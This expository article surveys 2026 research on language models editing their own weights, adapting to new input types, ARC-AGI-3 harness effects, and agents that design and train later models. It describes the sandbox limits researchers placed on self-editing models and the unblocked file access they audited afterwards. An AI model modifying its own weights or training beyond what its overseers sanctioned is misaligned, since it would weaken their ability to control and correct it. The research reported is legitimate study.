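An edit can fail because the model is bad at editing, or because its weakness has no cause that a small edit could remove. To tell these apart, Fan and colleagues planted a fault that they knew an edit could fix. In a copy of the model, they overwrote eight rows of the matrix that holds the outgoing weights of the neurons in layer 30 of 64. The replacements were random numbers with 200 times the spread of the original weights. The copy then solved none of 200 held-out problems. They told the model only that a fault had corrupted some values in a copy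 of its weights.

The undamaged model made the repairs, reading and testing only the weights of the damaged copy. The damaged copy produced broken text and probably could not have written the repair code itself. The result is therefore closer to one animal treating another than to an injured animal recovering, which is the comparison Fan and colleagues make.

The model first hypothesized that the damage was in the earliest layers, because the copy's hidden states grew sharply with depth. Its first edits failed. It then divided the largest weight in each output matrix by the median weight. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162 in any other. The model repaired the damaged matrix by limiting every weight to 15 times the median, or about 0.108, which reduced one weight from 10.1 to 0.108. Because it also judged the damage to be widespread, it applied the same rule to 19 matrices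 in layers 0 to 10.

| Version | Held-out problems solved |
|---|---|
| Undamaged model | 58.5% |
| Damaged copy | 0.0% |
| Damaged copy with the whole repair | 33.0% |
| Damaged copy with only the change to layer 30 | 55.0% |
| Damaged copy with only the other 19 changes | 0.5% |

The model had found the right matrix, and changing that matrix alone restored nearly all the lost accuracy. But it mistakenly believed the damage was widespread, which left accuracy 22 points lower than it could have been.

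The repaired rows did not resemble the originals. The repair worked because the network can tolerate eight rows of meaningless numbers if they are small. The researchers' trials of different noise levels support this. On 24 easy problems, the undamaged model scored 69.8%, and copies with noise at 20 and 60 times the normal spread scored 70.8% and 66.7%. Only the noise at 200 times the normal spread broke the model. Noise that strong is also easy to find because it leaves weights far larger than any others. A fault that made a model subtly dishonest, for example, would probably not produce such unusually large weights.

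The researchers then tested the repaired copy on 600 problems from six image benchmarks. It solved 70.2%, compared with 7.3% for the damaged copy and 84.3% for the undamaged model, although the model had used only text problems while working on the repair. Text and images pass through the same layers, so removing a fault in layer 30 should help with both. The image results confirm that the repair reached the fault, but they are not evidence of a separate skill.

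The Python session in these experiments did not block access to the researchers' files, which included the original weights and the record of the damage. So the researchers read all 573 code runs from nine sessions, and found that none had opened either.

### Smaller models

Fan and colleagues gave the same tasks to three smaller models from the Qwen3.5 family:

| Weights | Editing itself | Repairing its damaged copy |
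|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | No edit | No edit |
| 4 billion | Withdrew an edit that scored 0% in every test | Still 0% |
| 9 billion | Submitted an edit that lowered accuracy from 47.5% to 0% | Still 0% |
| 27 billion | 57.2% to 58.3% (first protocol) | 0% to 33.0% |

Nine in ten of the smallest model's code runs in the self-editing session produced an error, and at one point the model described itself as a text model with no actual weights to edit. The 4-billion-weight model ran 17 paired tests, and its edited version solved no problems in any of them. It still kept adding changes until it had altered 240 groups of weights, and it withdrew them all only at the end. The 9-billion-weight model tested its edits only on problems it got wrong before editing, so its tests could not reveal a loss of accuracy. It submitted an edit that made it write garbled text. Only the 27-billion-weight model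 consistently changed its plans when a test went badly.

Fan and colleagues conclude that models' ability to rewrite themselves emerges with scale. The evidence is thin, because it rests on one complete session per task for each smaller model. The largest model withdrew its edit when it worked under the same 16,384-token limit as the smaller models. It succeeded in a session with a lower limit, which gave it an advantage because it could run many more tests. The smaller models never had a session like that on their own weights.

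Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-WSP*, got large gains by having a much smaller model edit itself. They used Qwen3.5-0.8B, the model that Astra had repaired. It was given a list of its groups of weights, picked one or two, and read some statistics about them. It then filled in a form instead of writing code. The form offered seven operations, such as multiplying a block of weights by a number. The researchers' software tested each edit on practice problems and kept it if it raised the number of correct answers by enough. The edited model then proposed the next edit.

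The best model from this process scored 61.0% on GSM8K, up from 11.8%. On MATH-500 the best score was 24.7%, up from 7.0%, and further rounds of editing raised some models to 32.2%. These are the best results from many runs. Runs the researchers had picked in advance gained an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500.

The model showed little understanding of what it was doing. For the edit that produced the 61.0% result, it read that the average of one group of weights was −1.979. It then multiplied a block of a second group by that number and added the number to a block of the first group. It explained that someone had multiplied the weights by −1.9795 by mistake and that it was undoing this, which would have required dividing. Another explanation consisted only of "The cost of one chair is $11," which the model had copied from an answer to a practice problem.

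Ling and colleagues then replaced the model with software that picked edits at random. On GSM8K, the random edits did as well as the model's, reaching 32.8% against 31.9% in a version of the experiment that listed the weights in random order. On MATH-500, random edits produced no improvement in the same number of attempts, while the model's edits reached 17.3%. Testing and selection therefore produced much of the improvement, but not all of it.

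Whether a small model can improve itself depends on how much of the work the surrounding software does. A model doesn't need to write working code if it can fill in a form instead, or to have good judgement if software accepts or rejects its edits. So the comparison of model sizes by Fan and colleagues measured programming and experimental skill as much as any knowledge a model has of its own weights.

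Their own best result could have a similar explanation. Forgetting rates may be an effective control in this family of models, one that many search methods would find. They did not compare the 27-billion-weight model's edits with random ones or with a simple search. The session 8 edit added a single number to the same bias in 48 layers, and a person could try ten such numbers in a day. Ling and colleagues also found some of their best edits in settings that control forgetting. In one case, changing only 16 such numbers in the first layer raised the MATH-500 score from 7.0% to 24.2%.

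### What the researchers supplied

The model chose the layers, the answers to compare and the strength of each edit, and nobody told it to change the forgetting bias. Fan and colleagues write that it "makes every choice itself", but they had narrowed the task in several ways.

- The opening summary pointed to the failure, because it reported how many answers ran out of tokens and how accurate the finished ones were.
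- The instructions described a research method: read the failed answers, find the components responsible, try several strengths, and compare the two versions on the same problems.
- The Python session included a function that computes the direction between two groups of hidden states and another that removes a share of a direction from a matrix. Used one after the other, they make the layer-8 edit.
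- The practice problems came with reference answers, so the model never had to work out whether an answer was right.

The session 8 edit was simpler than the layer-8 edit, but it is better evidence of the model's own initiative because it needed neither of the two functions. The main limit on wider use is that the method, like SEAL, depends on reference answers, which many tasks outside mathematics don't have.

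### Building one edit on another

Recursive self-improvement, in which each improved version makes the next improvement, requires edits that accumulate. *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested this with a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, over five generations. In each generation, the current model answered 500 new problems and compared its hidden states on right and wrong answers. It then wrote eight edits, each in a separate session. The software scored them on a fixed set of 500 problems that the model could not read, and merged the best edit into the weights if it improved the score. The resulting model started the next generation.

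Accuracy on the fixed set rose from 73.95% to 76.45%, with gains of 1.20, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.70 points in the first four generations and none in the fifth. On a separate test set that the loop never used, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%.

The smaller gain on the test set is probably the better estimate, because picking the best of eight edits by their scores on one set of problems favours edits that scored well on it by chance. The test gain of 1.45 points is 29 more correct answers out of 2,000, so chance could account for some of it. Even so, the study is evidence that edits can build on one another, which the sessions of Fan and colleagues could not show.

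Neither this study nor the one by Ling and colleagues found that a model gets better at editing as it improves. The gains in *Recursive Self-Editing* shrank after the first generation, except in the fourth. Ling and colleagues ran a version in which the original model proposed every edit and only the copy solving the problems changed. On average, this version did about as well as the one in which the editor changed too.

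### One family of models, one kind of problem

All three studies used Alibaba's Qwen models and mathematics problems. The edits helped Fan and colleagues' 27-billion-weight model mostly by letting it finish its reasoning before it ran out of tokens, so a model that seldom runs out may gain little from them. Astra and Claude could not improve Gemma, which rarely loops. Nobody has reported a language model editing its own weights to become better at writing, translation or programming.

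On 26 November, ten days after the preprint appeared, *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), by the Rio Times' automated newsroom, reported that no independent group had repeated the experiment. The other two studies are related, but they used different models and procedures, so they are not replications.

On the five questions, the three systems differ mainly in who decided to keep a change:

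| | Qwen3.5-27B, second protocol | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed? | Weights | Weights | Weights |
| Who proposed it? | The model | The model, from a list of operations | The model |
| Who or what applied it? | Code that the model wrote | The researchers' software | Code that the model wrote, and software that merged the result |
| Who decided to keep it? | The model, after seeing the software's check | The researchers' software | The researchers' software |
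| Did it last? | As a saved edit, but the next session started from the original weights | Yes, and later edits built on it | Yes, and later edits built on it |

By these answers, Fan and colleagues' 27-billion-weight model came closer to changing itself than any earlier system that changed a language model's weights. It proposed and wrote the edit and decided whether to submit it. In SEAL and SIA, software or another model made at least one of those decisions. People still set the goal and built the tests, and the researchers chose to evaluate each submitted edit.

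Fan and colleagues recommend testing every self-edited model for safety as well as ability, then having a person confirm it before anyone uses it. Their own tests measured only accuracy on mathematics and whether the models finished their answers.

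## Why language models do not adapt by themselves to a new kind of input

The models that edited their own weights practised on mathematics problems in text, which they could already read. Adapting to a new modality, meaning a new kind of input or output, would be a larger change. For example, a model that had only read text would have to learn to interpret photographs or sound.

Language models fail on inputs for different reasons, and each has its own remedy:

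- *No channel.* The model has no way of turning the input into hidden states. A text-only model is in this position when someone gives it a photograph.
- *Weak skill.* The model takes the input in but gets too little out of it. It may recognise a dog in a photograph and still miscount its legs.
- *An unfamiliar task.* The model can read the input but doesn't know the rules or the goal. An example is a board game that arrives as text, without instructions.

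Engineers enable a model to take a new kind of input by building and training new parts. Companies mostly improve a weak skill by training a new version of the model. A model can sometimes master an unfamiliar task while it runs, without any change to its weights.

### What a text-only model lacks

A language model first looks up each token in a table called the input embedding. The table has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and a token's row becomes its first hidden state, from which the model computes everything else.

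A digital photograph consists of brightness values, not tokens. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of these values, three for each pixel, and the model's token table has no row for a pixel or for the image of a dog's ear. Software could treat the bytes of the image file as characters, but the model would receive a long string of gibberish, and its training never connected such strings with what a picture shows.

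Engineers solve this with two additions. An image encoder is a network that turns pictures into lists of numbers, and a connector converts those lists into a form that the language model can use. A common design works like this:

1. *Cut.* Software divides the picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. A 224 by 224 picture gives 14 rows of 14 squares, or 196 patches.
2. *Encode.* The image encoder, which has its own training on pictures, turns each patch into a list of, for example, 1,024 numbers.
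3. *Project.* The connector converts each list to the length of the language model's hidden state, which might be 4,096 numbers.
4. *Insert.* The software puts the 196 converted lists into the sequence, where the rows for tokens would normally go. The language model's layers then process them like any other hidden states.

The simplest connector is a single table of weights, *P*:

*h* = *Pz*

Here *z* is the encoder's list of numbers for one patch, and *h* is the list that enters the language model. If *z* is (0.5, 2) and the rows of *P* are (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), then *h* is (1, 2, −1.5), so *P* turns a list of two numbers into a list of three. At the sizes above, *P* has about 4.2 million weights.

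Those weights start out random, so at first the language model can't interpret the converted lists. Training adjusts the weights using captioned pictures. The software inserts the patches of a beach photograph, followed by the caption "A dog on the sand", and measures the probability the model gave to "dog". It then works out how a small change to each weight in *P* would have raised that probability. The calculation passes back through the whole language model, but the software needs to change only the connector.

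In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) left every weight of a 7-billion-weight language model unchanged. They trained an image encoder from scratch on about 3 million captioned pictures, so that its output worked as a short prefix to the text. Without training on such questions, the system correctly answered 29.5% of the questions in a standard test about photographs. A control version that received only black pictures scored 26.2%, because many of the questions have a likely answer that needs no picture. With four worked examples in the context, the scores were 38.2% and 33.3%. Seeing the pictures therefore improved the scores by only 3.3 and 4.9 percentage points.

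In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Grover and colleagues (2021) froze the attention heads and neurons of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. They trained a new input layer, a new output layer and a few small sets of numbers in between, together about 0.1% of the weights. The resulting network recognised handwritten digits, each split into 64 small patches, about 98% of the time. A network whose frozen part held random numbers reached about 92%, so much of the accuracy on that task came from the newly trained layers.

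Both studies found that the body of a language model can process material that was not in its training data. But people designed how that material enters the model, collected the examples and ran gradient training on the new parts. The language model did not propose the change or help make it.

Developers now train many leading models on pictures as well as text, so these models have an image channel from the start. Qwen3.5-27B has one, and GPT-6 Astra can operate a computer from screenshots. A missing channel is now mainly a problem for signals that developers did not train the model on, such as the raw output of a new laboratory instrument.

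### Models that see badly

Language models can accept a new kind of input without using it well. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a stripe to an Adidas-like logo or a leg to an animal. Leading models counted perfectly in the ordinary pictures but were right only about 17% of the time on the altered ones, where they tended to give the usual number. Telling them to check again, or to rely only on the picture, raised accuracy by about two percentage points.

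*BabyVision* (2026) tested visual skills that children have before they can talk much, with 388 questions that need little knowledge of language. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best of the leading models in the study, scored 49.7%. Adults averaged 94.1%, and six-year-olds also did better than the model.

The information can be lost at several points. A small patch grid may lose it before it reaches the language model. For example, shrinking a screenshot from 3,840 pixels wide to 224 leaves a 24-pixel-wide icon less than two pixels across, and no later layer can recover its shape. Developers reduce this loss by using larger pictures or several close-ups, which take up more of the context.

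In other cases, the information reaches the language model, but the model doesn't use it. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared complete models with their own image encoders. On tasks such as judging depth or matching points between two pictures, the encoder's output contained enough information to do well, but the complete model did little better than chance. The researchers traced most of the loss to the language model, which relied on what it had learned to expect from text. Better training of the language model could reduce this weakness without changing how it receives images.

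Some visual scores have since risen quickly. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which asks a model to find a described item on a screenshot. OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 76.9%. On a test of reading printed string quartet music, where 1 is perfect, Astra scored 0.84 and Sol scored 0.19. These are OpenAI's own figures for specialised tasks, so they don't show how much of the gap on elementary questions like those in *BabyVision* has closed.

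The gains in reading music came with a new model, Astra, whose abilities OpenAI attributes to advances in its training. GPT-5.6 Sol did not become better at this through use.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes an interactive successor to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, whose grid puzzles SEAL practised on. The successor is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the game responds, and plan. The games avoid language and outside knowledge and rely only on basic ideas such as objects. Human testers could solve all of them.

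*Schema* (2026), a preprint on agents that learn the rules of unknown environments, describes the games. Each frame is a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The 25 public games have 183 levels in total, and the organisers use another 55 games for their own evaluations and 55 more for a competition. Later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones.

The ARC-AGI-3 games look visual to a person, but the model receives text. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), each action returns a text representation of the frame and the level number. Every language model can read that format, so the games test learning an unfamiliar task rather than handling a new kind of input.

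The score rewards players for finishing levels in few actions:

score = min( *C* / *T*, Σ *l* × min(1.15, (*h* / *a*)²) / *T* )

- *l* is a level's number, so later levels count for more, and Σ adds up the levels that the player completed.
- *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline for that level, and *a* is the number the player used.
- *T* is the sum of all the level numbers in the game, and *C* is the sum for the completed levels.

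In a game with three levels, *T* is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Suppose the human baseline is 20 actions for level 1 and 30 for level 2. An agent takes 40 actions on level 1 and 30 on level 2, and never finishes level 3. Level 1 earns 1 × (20/40)² = 0.25 and level 2 earns 2 × 1 = 2, so the agent's score is 2.25 / 6, or 37.5%. Without finishing level 3, it could not have scored more than 3 / 6, or 50%, however few actions it took on the first two levels.

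Because of the squared term, a player who uses twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit, so people can solve every game and still score well below 100%. OpenAI estimates from the organisers' records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

*ARC-AGI-3* reports that every leading AI system scored below 1% on its test in March 2026. The next round of models did no better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which examined 160 recorded attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one version of the test and 99.9% on another.

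### One model with two harnesses

The two versions used the same kind of games and the same model, but different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations instead of losing the early parts.

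The organisers ran Astra with six settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's July experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol helps explain the gap. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but had to work the game out again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so that limit allows about 42 frames at one character per cell. Games can run much longer; ARC Prize quotes notes that Astra wrote as late as frame 708 of one game.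 On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries. With those changes, it also wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

A player that can see only its last 40 or so moves, and none of its earlier thinking, will seem unable to learn, whatever its ability. Some of the low scores earlier in the year therefore reflected the scaffold as well as the models. The size of the scaffold's effect on the older models' scores is unknown, because the published comparisons cover only the later models.

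Retained reasoning probably does not fully explain Astra's result. With effort set to none, there should have been little hidden reasoning to keep, but the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%, so compaction is the more likely cause there. Oddly, Astra scored lower in the Standard column with low effort than with none. A model that does no hidden thinking may put more of its conclusions into its visible notes, which the Standard harness preserves. The organisers do not explain the lower score, and it may have another cause.

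TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news coverage widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different harnesses. But its headline gives the harness too much credit. On the Standard harness, moving from Sol to Astra added 55 points, while Astra's best scores on the two harnesses differ by 37 points. With the same pair of settings, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, far below Astra. A good harness lets a model use what it has learned so far in a game, but the model still has to do the learning.

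The companies and the test's organisers disagree about which score matters. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied to OpenAI in July that official scores avoid provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. OpenAI argues that its models are trained with their reasoning retained and that its products run them that way. A customer choosing a product wants the score with that product's own scaffold, while someone comparing models wants the same conditions for all of them. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, and says a future artificial general intelligence should manage with the Standard harness.

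By November, other companies had similar results. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. These figures probably come from provider-specific harnesses. *ARC Prize 2026*, a short news report (Faisal, 2026), gives 70.3% for GPT-6.2 and 81.2% for Fable 5.2 on the Standard harness.

Astra did change how it worked during a game. It wrote notes in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which records an ordered plan for moving two coloured mechanisms. In the Provider Adapter harness at max effort, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. By the five questions, the note-taking is a change of context. Astra wrote the notes, the harness stored them, and nothing separately checked whether they were right. They lasted for that game, and the weights did not change.

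The games also suit this kind of adaptation because they have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same state always has the same effect. ARC Prize notes that the real world is more complex and open-ended, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

### Whether self-editing could add a channel

Astra could learn a game from its notes because the frames arrived as text, but the notes could not have enabled it to process a new kind of input. The existing experiments on weight editing excluded that possibility by design, although editing weights changes a model more deeply than taking notes and might therefore seem a better way to achieve it.

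Fan and colleagues let their 27-billion-weight model replace a table of weights only with another of the same shape. The software blocked edits to the input embedding, the final normalisation step and the output layer, and the Python session could not load another model or use the network. Under those rules, a text-only model could not add a row to its table of tokens, attach a connector or build an image encoder. In the formula *y* = *f*(*θ*, *c*), the edits could change the weights *θ* but not the function *f*, which determines which inputs the model can accept.

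Repairing the damaged copy also restored its skill with images, but this was not adaptation to a new kind of input, because the model's developers had trained its image channel before the experiment. On ScreenSpot-v2, another test of finding items on screenshots, the damaged copy got none of 100 screens right, the repaired copy 89 and the undamaged model 93. On image problems, the damaged copy often stopped after a few dozen tokens without giving an answer, or repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. Removing the fault that stopped it from answering let it use its old skill again. The same repair in a text-only model would have restored only its skill with text.

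The researchers chose these restrictions, and someone could relax them. Suppose a text-only model could edit its input embedding and its scaffold. It might pick 256 tokens that people hardly ever use, assign each one a level of brightness, and write a program that turns a greyscale picture into a string of them. The model could then take in the picture, but it would still need weights that recognise a dog in 50,176 brightness tokens. Engineers get such weights by training on millions of pictures.

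The evidence on writing such weights by reasoning is discouraging. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits were right only about half the time, and digits are among the easiest images to recognise. None of the three self-editing studies tried to add a new kind of input, so there is no direct evidence that it is impossible, but their methods strengthened or adjusted abilities the models already had from earlier training.

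### Turning other formats into text

A model can often convert an unfamiliar format into one it already reads, so it doesn't always need a new channel. Agents do this by writing programs, as Live-SWE-agent did to read its library records.

ARC-AGI-3 has produced more elaborate examples. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run its own code. For each game, Astra wrote programs to read the board, track its state and search for good moves. In a maze game with guards, it began with a program for finding paths, then added programs for combat, for predicting patrol movements and for comparing its predictions with what happened. Human testers had no such tools, so these results measure Astra together with its software.

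Much smaller models can use the same method. ARC Prize (2026) gave first place in a mid-year contest to Tufa Labs, whose entry used a small open-source model. The software turned the state of the game into Python variables, and the model treated each game as a programming problem. Tufa Labs later won the full ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, according to Faisal.

Converting a format to text works well when the content is compact and follows rules. A game frame takes about 4,096 tokens. A 224-by-224-pixel photograph written out as numbers would take about 300,000 tokens if each of its 150,528 values needed one token and a separator. An encoder and connector deliver the same photograph in 196 hidden states, with much of the shape recognition already done. The same strengths and limits apply to Astra's reading of raw weights as digits, which worked best where the numbers had a regular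 layout.

An agent can also run a program that contains a trained network, such as a speech recogniser, and read the transcript. The agent's scaffold can then take in sound, although the model still can't. This is useful, but someone had to train the recogniser, and the model gets only what the program writes down. A transcript may omit that the speaker was crying, and an image caption that mentions a dog on a beach probably won't describe the dog's legs.

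Results from robot control may count against the view that models need special training for each new setting. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's claim that Claude Fable 5.2 controls physical robots much better than earlier Claude models, including on tasks for which it was never explicitly trained. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.2 beat most AI systems built specifically for robots on RoboDojo, a public benchmark in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. If this holds up outside the company, a general model can transfer what it knows to a very different kind of work. However, the model still receives the robot's surroundings as images, a kind of input that Anthropic had already trained it to process.

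An agent has fewer options when a signal has no documented format and no existing decoder. It could look for regularities in the numbers and write a program based on them, as Astra did with the games. If that failed, it would have to collect examples, design an encoder and run gradient training, as the engineers did in 2021. A coding agent with enough data and computing power could carry out many of those steps, and the result would be a new version of the model.

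## Models that help design and train later models

An agent that writes training code, prepares examples, runs tests and chooses what to try next can also alter a network's architecture, which the self-editing experiments did not allow. The network it changes is usually a different model or a later version of itself.

### Redesigning a network while it trains

doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), a company blog post of 6 November, describes an agent working inside another network's training run. Ordinary training changes only the weights. This agent could also change the training data, the measure of error, the rule that turns gradients into new weights, and the architecture.

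The agent changes the architecture by writing a small program and inserting it into the network as an extra layer, which doubleAI calls a code layer. The company's clearest test used CLRS-Text, a set of exercises in classical algorithms. A network trained to sort lists of 4 and 8 numbers may do well on those sizes but fail on lists of 6, because gradient training often produces shortcuts that work only for the training data. A sorting program applies the same rule to a list of any length.

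In its simplest form, a code layer would change the hidden state *h* like this:

*h*(new) = *h* + *g* × *c*(*h*)

Here *c* is the program and *g* is a number that sets how much the network relies on it. The agent writes *c*, and gradient training can adjust *g* along with the other weights.

The agent also needs to know which program to add. While training nanochat, a small chat model, it came up with a measure that doubleAI calls the phantom gradient, which estimates what the network needs but lacks. A calculation of this kind is possible because a gradient exists even for a part that isn't there yet. With *g* at zero, the program has no effect, but the training software can still work out how the error would respond if *g* rose. Suppose the error falls by 2 for each unit added to the first number in the hidden state, and rises by 1 for each unit added to the second:

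| Program | What it would add | Effect on the error as *g* starts to rise |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | Falls at a rate of 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | Rises at a rate of 1 |
| C | (0.5, 1) | No change |

Program A is the best candidate. doubleAI's measure may work differently, but its agent also ranks candidate programs by how well they meet the network's needs and adds the best one.

On CLRS-Text, the network without code layers solved 33% of problems at sizes between those it had trained on, and training it for twice as long did not close the gaps. With code layers added during training, it solved 79%. The exercises suit the method unusually well, since textbook programs that get every answer right already exist. The result shows that an agent can fit exact rules into a network. It is weaker evidence on whether an agent could supply a skill that nobody knows how to write down, and doubleAI concedes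 that the many statistical patterns in large data sets cannot be written as rules.

In an experiment that comes close to self-modification, doubleAI had the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash act as the agent working on itself, with a code layer that reads the model's hidden states. Its accuracy on two 2026 mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT, rose from 64% to 71%. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the gain may amount to a few problems. The accuracy figures come from the company, which describes them as early results.

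### AlphaEvolve and the cost of training

A model can also make its successors cheaper to train. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program. Other software runs and scores each version, and the system uses the stored results to choose programs for the next prompts.

One of the programs AlphaEvolve improved was a matrix multiplication routine used to train Gemini. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide a large multiplication into smaller ones, which made the routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so Gemini had helped to speed up its own training.

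Amdahl's law explains why a large gain in one routine became a small gain overall:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of total time spent on the improved part, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. With *s* = 1.23 and an overall saving of 1%, *p* is about 5%, so even if the routine took no time, Gemini's training time would have fallen by only about 5%. To speed up training much more, AlphaEvolve would have to improve many other parts.

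The change also did not affect what Gemini could do, because the new routine performs the same multiplication. In a separate mathematical project, AlphaEvolve did change how a training procedure works. It rewrote the optimiser, starting weights and measure of error in a gradient-based search for faster ways to multiply matrices, and 15 successive changes led to the final version.

People supply the problem that AlphaEvolve works on. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a programmer starts the process with instructions, a first version of the code and an evaluator that scores later versions. Google DeepMind reported setting up most of its mathematical experiments within hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using the system for mathematics, found that experts spent many months refining their goals because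 they discovered unstated constraints only when they saw the results. It is easy to specify how to score code for speed, but much harder to specify how to score mathematics for interest.

### A training campaign run by agents

After a model's first and largest stage of training, developers put it through post-training, which includes fine-tuning it to reason better or follow instructions. A research team usually spends weeks trying different data and settings. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) gave this work to AI agents at Amazon. The agents trained a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron with 30 billion weights, aiming for a high score in a public contest on reasoning puzzles.

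The researchers first prepared a kit containing the base model, the training code, the data pipeline and the tests. They also wrote a fixed set of rules, which they call a constitution. The agents then ran four rounds over several weeks without human help:

1. Eight identical agents each took a copy of the kit. One reran the baseline to show how much scores varied by chance. Each of the others explored a different kind of change, such as a new mix of training data.
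2. Each agent edited its copy, trained a model, fixed any failures and recorded the results.
3. Another agent combined the eight records and added the scores from the contest's public leaderboard.
4. A "meta agent" used this summary to rewrite the search policy, a document telling the next eight agents what to explore and what to avoid. It could read the constitution but could not change it.

Every round started again from the original kit rather than the previous winner's weights, so improvements passed from round to round through the written policy.

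| Round | Score on the team's own test | Score on the public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting kit | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The final model placed 8th out of roughly 4,000 entries, and the best human entry scored 0.87.

In round 3, the agents concentrated on equation puzzles, which looked like the model's weakest area. They raised its score on those puzzles from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but its leaderboard score barely changed. In another run, an agent gave these puzzles less weight in training, and the model got worse at them but its leaderboard score did not fall. The meta agent then switched from asking for higher internal test scores to asking for changes that might lower those scores but improve the leaderboard score.

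Shi and colleagues regard this reversal as their most important finding because the agents had changed what counted as evidence. But people had already written a rule into the constitution requiring the meta agent to treat the leaderboard as the authority and watch for a gap between the two scores. The agents' contribution was to work out that the gap had become serious and what to do about it.

The leaderboard score is also less independent than the paper's term "held-out" suggests, because the agents received it after each round and used it to plan the next. The evidence comes from one campaign, with one base model and one contest. Shi and colleagues have since run the same system on versions of Nemotron with 120 and 550 billion weights, but they had no human results at those sizes to compare with.

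Later work supports this at a smaller scale. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a November preprint, tested an agent on four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, and the agent beat the other automated systems on all four. Its best version of the smallest model came close to the 68.90% that the developers' own tuned version scored at writing code.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran two coding agents in a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. After about 10,000 runs, the best agent, which used Anthropic's Opus, took 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990. The agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed fresh human records to keep improving.

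### Figures from Anthropic and OpenAI

The companies that build the leading models have published figures on how much of this work their models do:

| Company's figure | What it counts | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026 | Code that Anthropic added to its own software | Anthropic |
| Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 | Work in which Claude can do most of a task from a general request, under human supervision | Anthropic, which used its own models to rate the work |
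| OpenAI has an automated "research intern", September 2026 | A system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | OpenAI |

The first figure, from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, measures the volume of code, and a routine test file can have as many lines as the code for an important new idea. The second, the 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work that Claude is said to lead, is closer to a measure of research. The news report *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) rightly puts "leads" in quotation marks, since people still supervise all of that work. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (ABC News, 2026) explains both the 26% figure and OpenAI's definition of an intern. Another weakness is that Claude rates the work, so errors in its judgement could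 inflate the share in ways that nobody outside the company can check.

OpenAI's researchers now also use agents much more. A chart from the company's September report, reproduced by Willison, shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the steepest rise, which began in late July, followed the arrival of the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The spending figures don't measure what researchers gained from using the agents.

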